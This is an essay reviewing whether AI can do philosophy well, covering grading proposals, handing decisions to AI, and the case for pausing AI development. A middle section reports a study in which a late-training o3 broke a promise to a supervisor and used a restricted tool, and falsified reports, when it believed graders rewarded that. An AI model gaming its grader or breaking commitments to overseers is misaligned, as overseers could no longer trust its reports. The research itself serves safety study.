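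Defending an answer well is also different from having a settled answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) asked models critical questions about moral arguments they had just given. The models generally withstood the questioning, and they tended to add conditions to their positions and seldom took anything back. But the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were consistent with one another. A skilled advocate might show the same pattern, and so might a philosopher who has thought hard about each case but never compared them.

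Consistency doesn't prove truth either. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on an 18-item questionnaire ten times each and then reworded every item. The average scores moved by only 0.15 of a scale point. The models seem more consistent than the philosophers whose choices changed with the wording of a disaster, though the tasks were very different. But a model that had learned a false view of the world and stuck to it would be just as consistent.

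Researchers can score AI models' answers to only some questions in decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a set of capability and attitude questions about problems like Newcomb's. One capability question asks whether a woman should wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A model can get this wrong by failing to follow the reasoning. An attitude question asks whether someone playing against an exact copy of themselves should cooperate or betray the copy. Decision theorists disagree about the answer, so researchers can report which one a model prefers but have no agreed way to score it.

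Another approach is to measure how closely models resemble experts. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compares the views of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers on the philosophy of science with those of models instructed to role-play as such people. Earlier work compared writing styles. According to a review, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), texts by GPT-3, a 2020 model, were comparable to those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, particularly for non-specialist readers. But a model that can imitate Dennett would do so equally well whether he was right or wrong about consciousness.

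None of these tests measures whether a model reaches correct answers to open philosophical questions. A model that reasons its way to the truth could get the same score as one that has only learned what experts find impressive. A company deciding whether to trust an AI's opinion about digital suffering needs to know which kind of model it has.

### Persuasion and flattery

Dai also predicts that AI will become good at persuasion sooner than at philosophy. Persuasion is easy to test, since a developer can ask people whether they changed their minds. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that language models were more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade. This line of research deals with people who are not experts, and persuading them is not always harmful. Another study they cite, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, found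 that people got more truthful answers from debates between more persuasive models. But the questions in that study had known answers, so the researchers could check whether persuasion had led people toward the truth.

Another reason to expect a lag is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Cooper and colleagues had worried that newer models would be worse judges because companies had trained them harder to please people, or because safety training had discouraged them from questioning accepted ideas. The rankings did not show this decline. But a model has much more opportunity to flatter when a user asks what it thinks of the user's own theory than when it scores a stranger's critique against fixed criteria.

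In one of the 2026 discussions, a participant argued that Claude already reasoned better about philosophy and had better starting values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public. On this view, AI should be compared with the people who will make the decisions, not with the best philosophers. Dai replied that AIs may give very different answers to different people, and wondered what answers Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his company's chatbot.

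Researchers could test whether a model flatters its users without knowing any philosophical answers. They could ask it the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and see whether it agreed with both. If it did, at least one of its answers would be wrong, just as a philosopher must be wrong somewhere if the order in which they consider two cases changes their verdict. Passing would show that the model doesn't flatter its users, but the opinion it gives everyone could still be false.

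### The contrast with mathematics

In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a question that was not conceptual. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Cooper and colleagues' examples of conceptual questions included whether humans have free will and whether GPT-5 is conscious, and philosophers still disagree about both.

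Success is much easier to see in mathematics than in philosophy, so this is not a direct measurement of the lag. If an AI had produced the correct theory of consciousness in the same month, it would have joined many rival theories, and nobody could have run a program to confirm it. AI may therefore be better at philosophy than its record suggests. But unrecognized ability does not help much with premise 3, because a company that has the correct theory gains little if it cannot distinguish that theory from a persuasive false one.

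Progress in mathematics can still help with parts of philosophy. Cooper and colleagues give the example of designing a fair voting system. Checking whether a list of requirements contradicts itself is a mathematical problem, and AI should now be able to solve many such problems quickly. But whether the requirements capture what people mean by fairness is a conceptual question. If AI finds the contradictions, philosophers will waste less time on impossible theories, and more of their remaining disagreements will be about starting points that no proof can settle.

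## Proposals for having AI do the philosophy

Today's models are poor judges of philosophical arguments, but a workable plan for making AI good at philosophy would weaken the case for slowing AI development. It would also weaken the case for prioritizing philosophy research now, because AI could soon do the same work faster. The four main proposals are to rely on philosophical competence coming with general intelligence, to have philosophers train AIs that then train better ones, to look for rules of reasoning that succeed on questions with known answers, and to build safe AI first and then ask it for help with philosophy.

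### How good the AI would have to be

The standard depends on what people would do with the answers. Handoff means giving AI the authority to make high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes this from handing off trust, which means letting AIs reach a position where they could betray people. People can hand off decisions without intending to, for example if officials still sign every order but do whatever the AI recommends.

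Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should aim to hand off decisions to AI. He says evolution gave humans only a limited amount of each virtue, but developers can deliberately aim for virtue when they build AI. A superintelligence would also be better at hard practical questions, such as how to keep rivals from wasting the resources of space in a race to claim them, and it could act when a decision has to be made faster than any human can think. He would hand off only to AIs that think carefully about moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result, because an AI that preserved the morality of the 21st century would also preserve its mistakes.

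This case doesn't require AI to find the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog gives only about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds them, but he adds in *Can AI do philosophy?* that AIs that miss them will probably still come closer than humans would.

His estimates of the stakes make handoff attractive even if it will probably fail. He guesses that a world run on a reasonable compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of a world run on the right values. If humans stay in charge, he expects that nobody will steer the world toward any particular values, and he guesses that such a world would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, human control is therefore worth less than 1. A handoff with a 10% chance of the best world and a 90% chance of a worthless one would be worth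 10. Anyone who would refuse that gamble must reject either his estimates or the practice of ranking gambles by their average value.

The fallback claim also depends on whether the AI has to beat humans working alone or humans who stay in charge and take advice from AI. Bentham's Bulldog replies that giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves wouldn't improve his play. He also expects people to ignore the most important advice, such as to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, because they won't like it. But we know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins games. AI philosophers have no comparable record, and a veto is more useful when nobody is sure how good the AI's judgment is.

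Bentham's Bulldog would not hand off to AIs yet. He first wants strong evidence that they are not scheming, that their preferences are stable, and that they don't want to lock in their present values. He also wants them to have done well in lower-stakes jobs, such as running a company. To test their philosophical ability, he suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing special tests. These conditions are sensible, but assessing philosophical ability this way relies on human graders, who may not be able to judge work better than their own.

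He also rejects the argument that handoff is especially dangerous because people can't undo it. He argues that humans have locked in harmful institutions too, and that an early handoff could include a legal process for taking power back. But humans could use that process only if the AIs cooperated, whereas if they keep control they can still hand it over later. That is a reason to wait if delay does little harm. Bentham's Bulldog worries that steps to prevent handoff in the short term make it less likely ever to happen.

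### Competence as a by-product

AIs may become good at philosophy as they become more generally intelligent, as humans did. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could go either way, so he proposes that developers write tests of philosophical ability and train AIs not to give sloppy philosophical answers.

At a minimum, he expects improved versions of today's models. These would be better than the best human philosophers at finding objections and stating claims precisely, but they would have no new ability to settle disputes. He thinks decisions would at least be more thoughtful, but most of the future's possible value would probably still be lost, because such AIs would be no closer to agreement than philosophers are now.

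If only conscious beings can solve some philosophical problems, Bentham's Bulldog says, people should build conscious AIs to solve them. But to tell whether they had succeeded, developers would need to know which systems are conscious, which is one of the questions they would want the AIs to answer. He also expects a world with superintelligence to produce better schemes for doing philosophy than anyone has thought of so far. He concedes that designing such a scheme might already require the ability to answer questions whose answers nobody can check.

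This proposal tends to conflate what Carlsmith calls capability and disposition. Even if general intelligence makes an AI able to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, the AI may not be disposed to do it. Similarly, a historian may know how a medieval theologian would have answered a question and still answer it differently.

Carlsmith's main worry is disposition, which he sees as one case of the wider problem of getting an AI to do its best work in fields where people cannot easily check the results. Philosophy may be an especially hard case. Alien species would probably reach similar methods for judging whether a new machine is safe, because some methods predict accidents better than others. Training on many different tasks may therefore push an AI toward the better ones. If human ethics is partly a product of historical chance, training may not similarly push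 an AI toward it.

A perfect match may not be necessary. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly whenever it counts, and Carlsmith thinks an AI with a somewhat inhuman idea of honesty could too. But small differences matter most in unusual cases, which are where people most need good philosophy.

### A ladder of graders

Another proposal is to build AIs' philosophical competence in stages, which Bentham's Bulldog calls an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers first design tests and grade AIs on them. Developers then modify the AIs to earn higher grades, until the best ones do philosophy somewhat better than most humans. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after, and so on. At every stage, the graders should reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views.

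The plan works only if graders can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. People seem able to do this, at least up to a point. Many readers can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good, though few could have written his books. Cooper and colleagues' experts could agree about how strong a critique was while disagreeing about its conclusion, so grading reasoning separately from conclusions looks feasible.

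But the same result suggests that good reasoning may not lead to a single answer. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal follower of Kant, who bases ethics on duties, might be neither better nor worse as a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, who bases it on total wellbeing. Philosophers could then keep improving forever without converging on one view. He thinks this is far from obvious, because anyone with enough skill in biology can see that evolution is true, and enough skill in philosophy may similarly reveal that some moral theories are true.

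He also allows graders to mark an AI down for a clearly absurd conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat. This rule is reasonable, but a correct moral theory might look equally absurd to people today. In an interview for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog and Moorhouse discussed how selecting against conclusions that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. Moorhouse also doubted that having AIs grade their successors would work as well as the plan requires.

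Small errors could accumulate along the ladder. Suppose each generation of graders has a 95% chance of preferring a real improvement to one that merely sounds impressive. The chance of ten generations without a mistake is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also have learned its standards from the graders that made it.

### Learning to please the grader

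An AI can earn a high grade by doing good philosophy or by working out what the grader likes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, looked for the second strategy in models trained on tasks other than philosophy. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

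The researchers therefore made the two aims conflict. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which graders reward finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. They tested both copies in a situation where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it.

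| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed graders reward finishing | Broke the promise if it believed graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. On average across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with graders over users and developers on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its preferences between authorities that did not grade it changed much less.

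Højmark and colleagues also checked whether their method detects this tendency by applying it to a different model, which other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. They suggest that reward-seeking grows during training because working out what the grader wants scores well on many kinds of task.

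None of this involved philosophy, and the o3 versions had not gone through the safety training that companies normally add before release. But the finding is a serious problem for the ladder. A bad program that pleases its grader will eventually crash, but no comparable failure would expose a bad theory of consciousness, and the AI that produced it may go on to grade the next generation. As Dai told Carlsmith, human evaluations do not seem safe once a superhuman system is trying to score well on them.

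The study's method might also help by extending the test for flattery from an AI's users to its graders. Developers could train one copy of an AI to believe that graders favor the view that simple programs can suffer, and another to believe that graders favor the opposite view, then ask both for their opinion. If each copy gave the answer it believed graders favored, developers would know not to trust the AI on that question. They would have to instill the beliefs through training, because models can recognize an obvious test. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 about a conflict between its grader and its user, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

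### Rules that win on checkable questions

In a 2024 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, proposed a way to rely less on graders' taste. Developers would write rules for good reasoning and train AIs to follow them. One rule might be to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if the political sides were reversed. Developers would measure how each rule affects accuracy on questions with known answers, then keep a small, simple set of the rules that work best. The set would have to be small because developers could get whatever answers they wanted from a long enough list of rules.

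Next, developers train an AI to deceive people while appearing to follow the rules. If it succeeds, they strengthen the rules and try again. Once the AI can no longer deceive people this way, honest AIs apply the rules to questions that nobody can check. Shulman thinks there is good reason to expect better results than people's current reasoning about those questions produces.

Shulman cites science as evidence that simple rules can make a large difference. In leading journals, perhaps half of published findings hold up when other researchers repeat the study. One cause of the failures is that researchers can choose how to present their data after seeing the results. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and he says that findings published this way hold up about as often as they should.

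Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which draws heavily on Shulman's ideas, applies the approach to forecasting. Researchers would find out which kinds of reasoning work for forecasts of up to a year and then use them for longer ones. The lessons should be simple enough for people to understand and consider applying elsewhere, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly". People couldn't do that with a 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results.

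Bentham's Bulldog calls Shulman's plan arguably the most promising. In his version, developers train several superintelligences with different approaches to reasoning. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. Developers then use the approaches that do best in mathematics, science and forecasting to answer the philosophical questions.

But he acknowledges that a way of reasoning that works for checkable questions may not work for the others. Suppose intuitions about particular cases are useless for predicting experiments, so an AI that ignores them wins the contest. Those intuitions may still be most of the evidence there is in ethics. The contest may also give no reason to trust one AI over another. Two AIs could make the same 10,000 forecasts but disagree about digital suffering because only one treats intuitions about strange minds as evidence.

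Shulman also suggests testing the rules on harder problems, such as whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. That would be an impressive test of reasoning under uncertainty, but history contains few such events. He notes that an AI trained on the answers about quantum mechanics would learn something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so the two questions are not independent tests.

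Developers could add philosophical questions whose answers seem beyond doubt and ask whether the winning rules are reasonable in themselves. Both changes would improve the plan, but they would also bring back the human philosophical judgment the contest was supposed to replace.

The plan looks strongest where a moral dispute rests on factual mistakes. Shulman cites people who wanted to bar women from certain professions because, they said, women did not want to enter them. If that had been true, the bar would have been pointless. Reliable AI could expose many errors of this kind. It would help less with disputes about digital suffering, which can persist even when people agree on the facts.

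### What agreement would prove

Several of these plans treat agreement between AIs as a sign of truth. Shulman compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about dinosaurs and plate tectonics, though their religions' creation stories conflict. He expects that if people on the political left and right separately trained AIs to make accurate predictions, the AIs would give the same answers, and even people who could not follow the reasoning would have grounds to believe them.

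Agreement among AIs is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all five will be right about 16.8% of the time and all five wrong about 0.2% of the time, so a unanimous answer is almost 99% likely to be correct. If all five repeat an intuition they absorbed from the same books, a unanimous answer is only 70% likely to be correct.

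AIs that learn their intuitions from human writing are probably somewhere in between. Training them to reason differently would help only partly, because they could still start from the same intuitions.

Developers could make the AIs more independent by training them on different texts. Forethought discusses training a model only on text more than 300 years old to test methods of long-range forecasting. Such a model might also show whether an AI can reason its way out of the moral errors of its time, for example by rejecting slavery without having been trained on the later arguments against it. But researchers would have to be sure that no modern ideas had leaked into the training data, and they would still be judging the model's answers by today's moral views.

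Agreement among AIs can also be useful even if it isn't evidence of truth. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments hand off decisions only when leading AIs from rival companies agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to bias the plan toward its own interests, but it would not protect against a mistake that all the AIs share.

### Safe AI first

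Carlsmith would postpone much of the philosophy, though not questions about manipulation. He thinks developers should first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and use them for work that doesn't require very human-like values. He includes alignment experiments in this work and, more controversially, much of the reasoning needed to argue that a new system is safe. Those AIs can then help people work out how to handle the delicate philosophical questions, perhaps by helping to build AIs that reason in a more human way, create digital emulations of human brains, or find a way to leave the questions mainly to ordinary human thought.

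He also thinks researchers can make real progress now. They can collect examples of people doing philosophy well, preferably when they have to apply an old concept to a new situation, since academic papers mostly argue at a more theoretical level. They can let AIs reflect on their own values, or even modify themselves, in a contained setting and see what happens. They can also develop scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

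In a 2019 exchange with Dai, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah favored a similar order, in which corrigible AI comes first and then helps people with philosophy, including metaphilosophy. They disagreed about whether AI can help with metaphilosophy if humans have made no progress on it themselves.

There is reason to doubt that an obedient AI could solve metaphilosophy. Someone who asks it to can't give it a good theory to start from, and may not recognize a good one when the AI produces it. By contrast, AI can help with cancer research partly because scientists already have theories to build on and can tell when a tumor has shrunk. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a similar objection to automating alignment research, raised by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do alignment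 research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI that learns from them may only repeat their bad ideas. Students who surpass their teachers usually have some way besides the teacher's opinion to find out when the teacher is wrong.

On the other hand, there may have been little progress only because hardly anyone has tried, as Dai himself often says. Ten people working full time on metaphilosophy for ten years would put in 100 years of work, while a million copies of an AI could put in more than 80,000 years of work in a month. If ordinary effort can solve the problem, past failure is weak evidence about whether AIs would succeed. But if the difficulty is that nobody can recognize the right theory, AIs will produce many more theories and people will still be unable to choose among them.

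Starting with corrigible AI has a clear advantage over handoff. If the AI fails at philosophy and people notice, they are still in charge and can try something else. If they don't notice, they may keep following its advice until they have handed off their decisions without meaning to. Dai has raised both possibilities. Besides worrying about AI that merely sounds wise, he asked in his reply to Carlsmith what would happen if AI became better than humans in most fields but still lagged in philosophy. He thought it would probably be too late to pause by then.

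Dai later noted that AIs might avert the problem by realizing that they are bad at philosophy, understanding why this is dangerous, and helping to bring about a pause. He expects AIs to lack this kind of strategic judgment by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.

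## What slowing AI development would buy

No proposal for getting AI to do philosophy well is ready to rely on. The case for delay is that people could use the extra time to improve their own philosophy or to build AI that is better at it. Whether they would make enough progress depends on how long the delay lasts and what happens during it.

### From weeks to millennia

A slowdown lowers the pace of AI development without stopping it. Governments could slow development with many separate measures, such as strict safety rules, liability for harm or limits on computing power. Each measure helps a little even if the others fail, and one leading country can act alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors this kind of delay and hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

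A short pause stops the training of more capable models for weeks or months. In 2023, an open letter proposed a six-month pause. Critics answered that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large models, and that chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or seriously deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. But his objection has less force for philosophy, because philosophers didn't need better models in 2023 to work on consciousness or ethics. A year gained then might have helped them as much as a year gained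 now.

A pause of decades is a much larger undertaking. The United States and China would probably have to agree to it and enforce it against companies as well as governments. The rules would also have to keep working as chips got cheaper and researchers found new ways to build AI. The long reflection could last for thousands of years and would also delay other irreversible steps, such as settling the galaxy.

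### An example with two speeds

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes technology advance ten times as fast as it does today and philosophy twice as fast. Five years would then bring 50 years of technological progress at today's pace but only 10 years of philosophical progress. People would face the decisions that come with the new technology after doing a fifth of the philosophical work they would have done if they had reached it without AI.

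METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The estimate covers AI progress at one company, not technology as a whole, and nobody has measured a tenfold speedup. But Lifland and colleagues forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, so the speedup could grow quickly.

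Now suppose governments pause AI development for 20 years before any of this happens, while other technology and human philosophy each make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace. AI development then resumes with the same two speeds, and technology reaches the 50-year mark in three more years. Philosophy gains another six years' worth of progress in that time, for a total of 26. The table compares this with other cases.

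| What happens | Calendar years until technology reaches the 50-year mark | Years' worth of philosophy by then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| 20-year AI pause, human philosophy continues | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| 20-year AI pause, human philosophy stands still | 23 | 6 | 44 |
| 2-year AI pause, after which AI speeds up philosophy tenfold too | 6.8 | 50 | 0 |

The pause narrows the gap if human philosophy keeps advancing, because each year's worth of technology that arrives during the pause comes with a full year of philosophy instead of a fifth of a year. If human philosophy stands still, the pause slightly widens the gap, because 20 years of ordinary technological progress shorten the AI-assisted period, when philosophy does advance. If governments stopped all technological progress for those 20 years and philosophy also stood still, the original gap of 40 would arrive 20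 years later.

Once AI development resumes after a successful pause, the gap between philosophy and technology grows by eight years' worth every year, as it would have without the pause. The delay helps with decisions that people must make when technology reaches a certain level, such as how to treat the first digital minds. But only AI that is better at philosophy would stop philosophy from falling further behind.

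For this reason, a two-year pause that fixed the AI would achieve far more than a 20-year pause that didn't. If the AI stayed the same and the decisions at the 50-year mark required 40 years' worth of philosophy, the pause would have to last 37.5 years. But nobody knows how to fix the AI in two years, or whether anyone could.

Dai expects a pause to help partly because he thinks humans, though bad at philosophy, have a better ratio of philosophical to technical competence than current AIs. The 20-year pause in the example is useful only under that assumption. He also thinks there may be some progress on metaphilosophy, or at least more interest in it, by the time AI development resumes. If the work turns out to be very hard, he would slow technological progress in general, and a pause in AI could set a precedent for that. In the example, stopping all technology for 20 years while philosophy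 continued would raise philosophy's total from 26 to 30.

In the example, philosophical progress accumulates steadily. But a field can also go for decades without settling anything and then advance quickly after one good idea. If philosophy advances this way, a pause might produce no progress, and a longer pause would help mainly by allowing more time for such an idea to appear.

### Why Dai thinks in decades

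Dai estimates that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, by comparing it with metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true) and the philosophy of mathematics. These fields are about the nature of morality and mathematics, much as metaphilosophy is about the nature of philosophy. Philosophers of mathematics still disagree about whether numbers exist, more than a century after logicians began to put mathematics on its modern foundations.

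This record makes it hard to believe that a pause of a year or two would give human philosophers enough time. But neither field has finished, so the record doesn't show that 30 or 50 years would be enough either. It also comes from small academic fields with no deadline, and a larger effort might go faster.

MacAskill questioned the focus on decades in the 2025 exchange. He favors slowing AI down, and in particular pausing when it reaches human level, but he would ask how much good each extra month does rather than whether a delay would solve a problem completely. He guessed that the value of lengthening the period when AI rapidly improves itself through better software grows no faster than the logarithm of the period's length. If the growth is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same value, so going from six months to a year does as much good as going from ten years to twenty, and is far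 easier to achieve.

MacAskill thinks the early months are worth even more than that, because research usually brings diminishing returns, there is a limit to how much good solving a problem can do, and even a short delay would keep people from being taken by surprise. On this view, people can also gain months without slowing AI development, for example by preparing AI to work on these problems earlier than it otherwise would.

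Dai replied that his argument didn't depend on the shape of this curve, but he gave three reasons why long pauses might be worth more than the logarithm suggests. The clearest is that a near-ideal future may require people to solve several problems. He illustrated this with the formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is the length of a pause in years and f is the chance of solving one problem, the chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the first decade adds twice as much as the second.

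If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving all of them is f to the fourth power, or about 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years, 59% after twenty and 77% after thirty. The second decade now helps slightly more than the first, and returns begin to diminish only after year ten. Someone who ended the pause after one year because the gains looked small would miss most of the benefit.

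Whether this applies depends on how much partial success is worth. If solving three of four problems secures most of the value, MacAskill's curve is more accurate. But he and Moorhouse have modeled the value of the future as a product of several factors, and anyone who accepts that model has a reason to accept Dai's curve.

His other two reasons are more speculative. If people find ways to raise human intelligence during a pause, each new generation could speed up the work, though this would take decades to have much effect. There may also be a threshold at which humanity understands enough to make a nearly ideal decision about AI, such as to wait until the overall risk is acceptable. The last bit of progress before that threshold would then be enormously valuable. But nobody knows where the threshold is, so a ten-year pause could end just short of it or far short of it.

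### Pausing now or later

People who agree that a pause would help still disagree about when to start it. In the April 2026 discussion, Davidson said he would choose an international pause in two years over one right away, because by then AI could help much more with the problems the pause was meant to solve. He thought a later pause could plausibly do ten times as much good, though he called his views tentative. If he is right, waiting is better unless it makes a pause less than a tenth as likely.

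He thought the willingness to pause AI development was limited and could be used up. He believed a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have achieved almost nothing, and people who see one pause achieve nothing may refuse another.

Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could build the institutions and precedent for later ones. If people ended the early pause only after learning how to build aligned AIs that were good at philosophy and strategy, those AIs would make later pauses easier and more useful. He granted that if there is only enough political will for one short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

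He also doubted that later AI would give the help Davidson expects, since he thinks it will lag in philosophy. A pause stops developers from building more capable models, but people can keep using existing ones. If those models speed up technology tenfold and philosophy only twofold, as in the two-speed example, the gap grows by eight years' worth of progress each year of the pause, unless governments also restrict the use of existing models. If the models speed up both tenfold, each year of a late pause brings ten years' worth of philosophy, and Davidson's preference looks right.

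Davidson wondered whether today's AI is capable enough to be made philosophically competent. He also suggested that a slowdown would be better than a pause of the same total length, because developers could deal with alignment problems as they appeared and build philosophical competence along the way. That seems right if building this competence depends on experience with stronger models. If it depends instead on understanding philosophy itself, stronger models may only make the AI's bad arguments more convincing.

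An early pause may also be easier politically. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) gives four reasons why it would be harder to wait and stop at human-level AI, defined as AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby intensely to continue. If it could speed up safety work, it could also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. One person working alone might then do what once took a team of experts, and inspectors would have trouble detecting such a small operation.

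The third reason concerns a company that plans to stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety at the last minute. It would have to choose between losing profit for certain and risking a catastrophe, and Dickens does not expect its leaders to choose rationally. Finally, human-level AI might change society so much that plans made beforehand would no longer work.

Dickens also gives a strong counterargument. The public already dislikes AI, and if it starts to take people's jobs, anger may create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes this happens but doesn't think people should wait for it. He also admits that by the time governments are ready to pause "as soon as possible", AI may already have reached human level.

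Lifland and colleagues recently forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027 if nobody slows it down, which is less than two years after April 2026. Someone who shares Davidson's view should therefore tie the pause to what AI can do rather than to a date. Governments would have to prepare in advance, since AI might start improving itself too fast for anyone to stop only months after it becomes useful for philosophy.

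In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a longer slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Under this plan, a short pause could be worthwhile even if philosophers made no progress during it.

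### The long reflection

Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its full potential. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* takes its description of the long reflection from the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which suggests spending perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value.

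Other proposed lengths include centuries or more (Ord), thousands or millions of years (Dai), and perhaps a million years (MacAskill), according to a definition that Hanson (2021) quotes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, his attack on the proposal. MacAskill accepts such figures because humanity could survive for billions of years. Spending 10,000 years deciding what to do would use one hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. Ord has calculated that people could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what they might achieve, though he thinks thousands would be ideal.

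Besides discussion, MacAskill would use this time to encourage societies to try different ways of living and to let people move between them fairly freely, because a society that attracts migrants is probably better for them in some way. He would also prevent any one society from dominating the rest.

Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks the proposed reflection would require far more control than its supporters realize. Small local choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, with much more intrusive powers than preventing nuclear war would require. He also expects that people would grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it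 forever.

Ord replied in 2026 that this attacks a straw man. He and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until people could be sure the risk was low, make a safer version, or conclude that the risk was unavoidable. Neither has proposed banning every new technology until someone proves it safe or the reflection is over.

This reply makes the long reflection much less oppressive but gives up some of the protection. Hanson's point about small changes still applies to whatever people continue to permit. A society could ban superintelligence and still slide into a bad set of values over 300 years through advertising, habit and ordinary politics. In an online discussion of Hanson's article, one participant would permit changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Another replied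 that almost nothing except extinction is strictly irreversible if people are willing to make any sacrifice to reverse it. Somebody would therefore have to decide how hard to reverse a change must be before it is forbidden, and that is partly a question about values.

Another critic worries that a society safe from war and competition would reason less well. Firms that misunderstand their customers lose money, and countries that misunderstand the world lose wars. Without such pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because people punish anyone who doubts them. The critic thinks this has already happened more in universities than in business. A reader added in a reply that people who form their values when nothing is urgently wrong may care less about helping others than people who grow up surrounded by suffering.

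These objections are strongest against a version of the long reflection that also stops economic growth. Under Ord's version, firms would still compete and scientists would still test their ideas with experiments. But philosophers cannot use competition or experiments to find out whether a program suffers, so even a society with both could be wrong about that for a very long time.

### Safety first or correction first

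Ord accepts Dai's Long Self-Correction as part of the same idea, but the two disagree about whether security or reflection should come first. Ord would "put out the current fires" and build good defenses against new ones before settling down to think. Dai wrote in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that humanity can become secure only once the correction is largely finished, because until then people could still talk themselves into a permanent mistake.

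Ord has conceded that his sequence of removing every trap and then reflecting is a simplification, since people would also discover traps along the way. Both proposals recommend next preventing anyone from building superintelligence for now. They diverge later, when the immediate dangers have passed and people have to decide how far they can trust themselves. Under Dai's approach, people would guard against their own confidence for much longer.

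Both men place this period before superintelligence. Ord says he always envisaged it that way and thinks MacAskill did too, because people can reflect without running the risk of building superintelligence. They could develop narrower and safer tools, and his examples are Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics software Mathematica. Dai adds that humans are too flawed to try building superintelligence before the correction. MacAskill's later idea of viatopia is similar, but he describes it as a state of society after superintelligence arrives.

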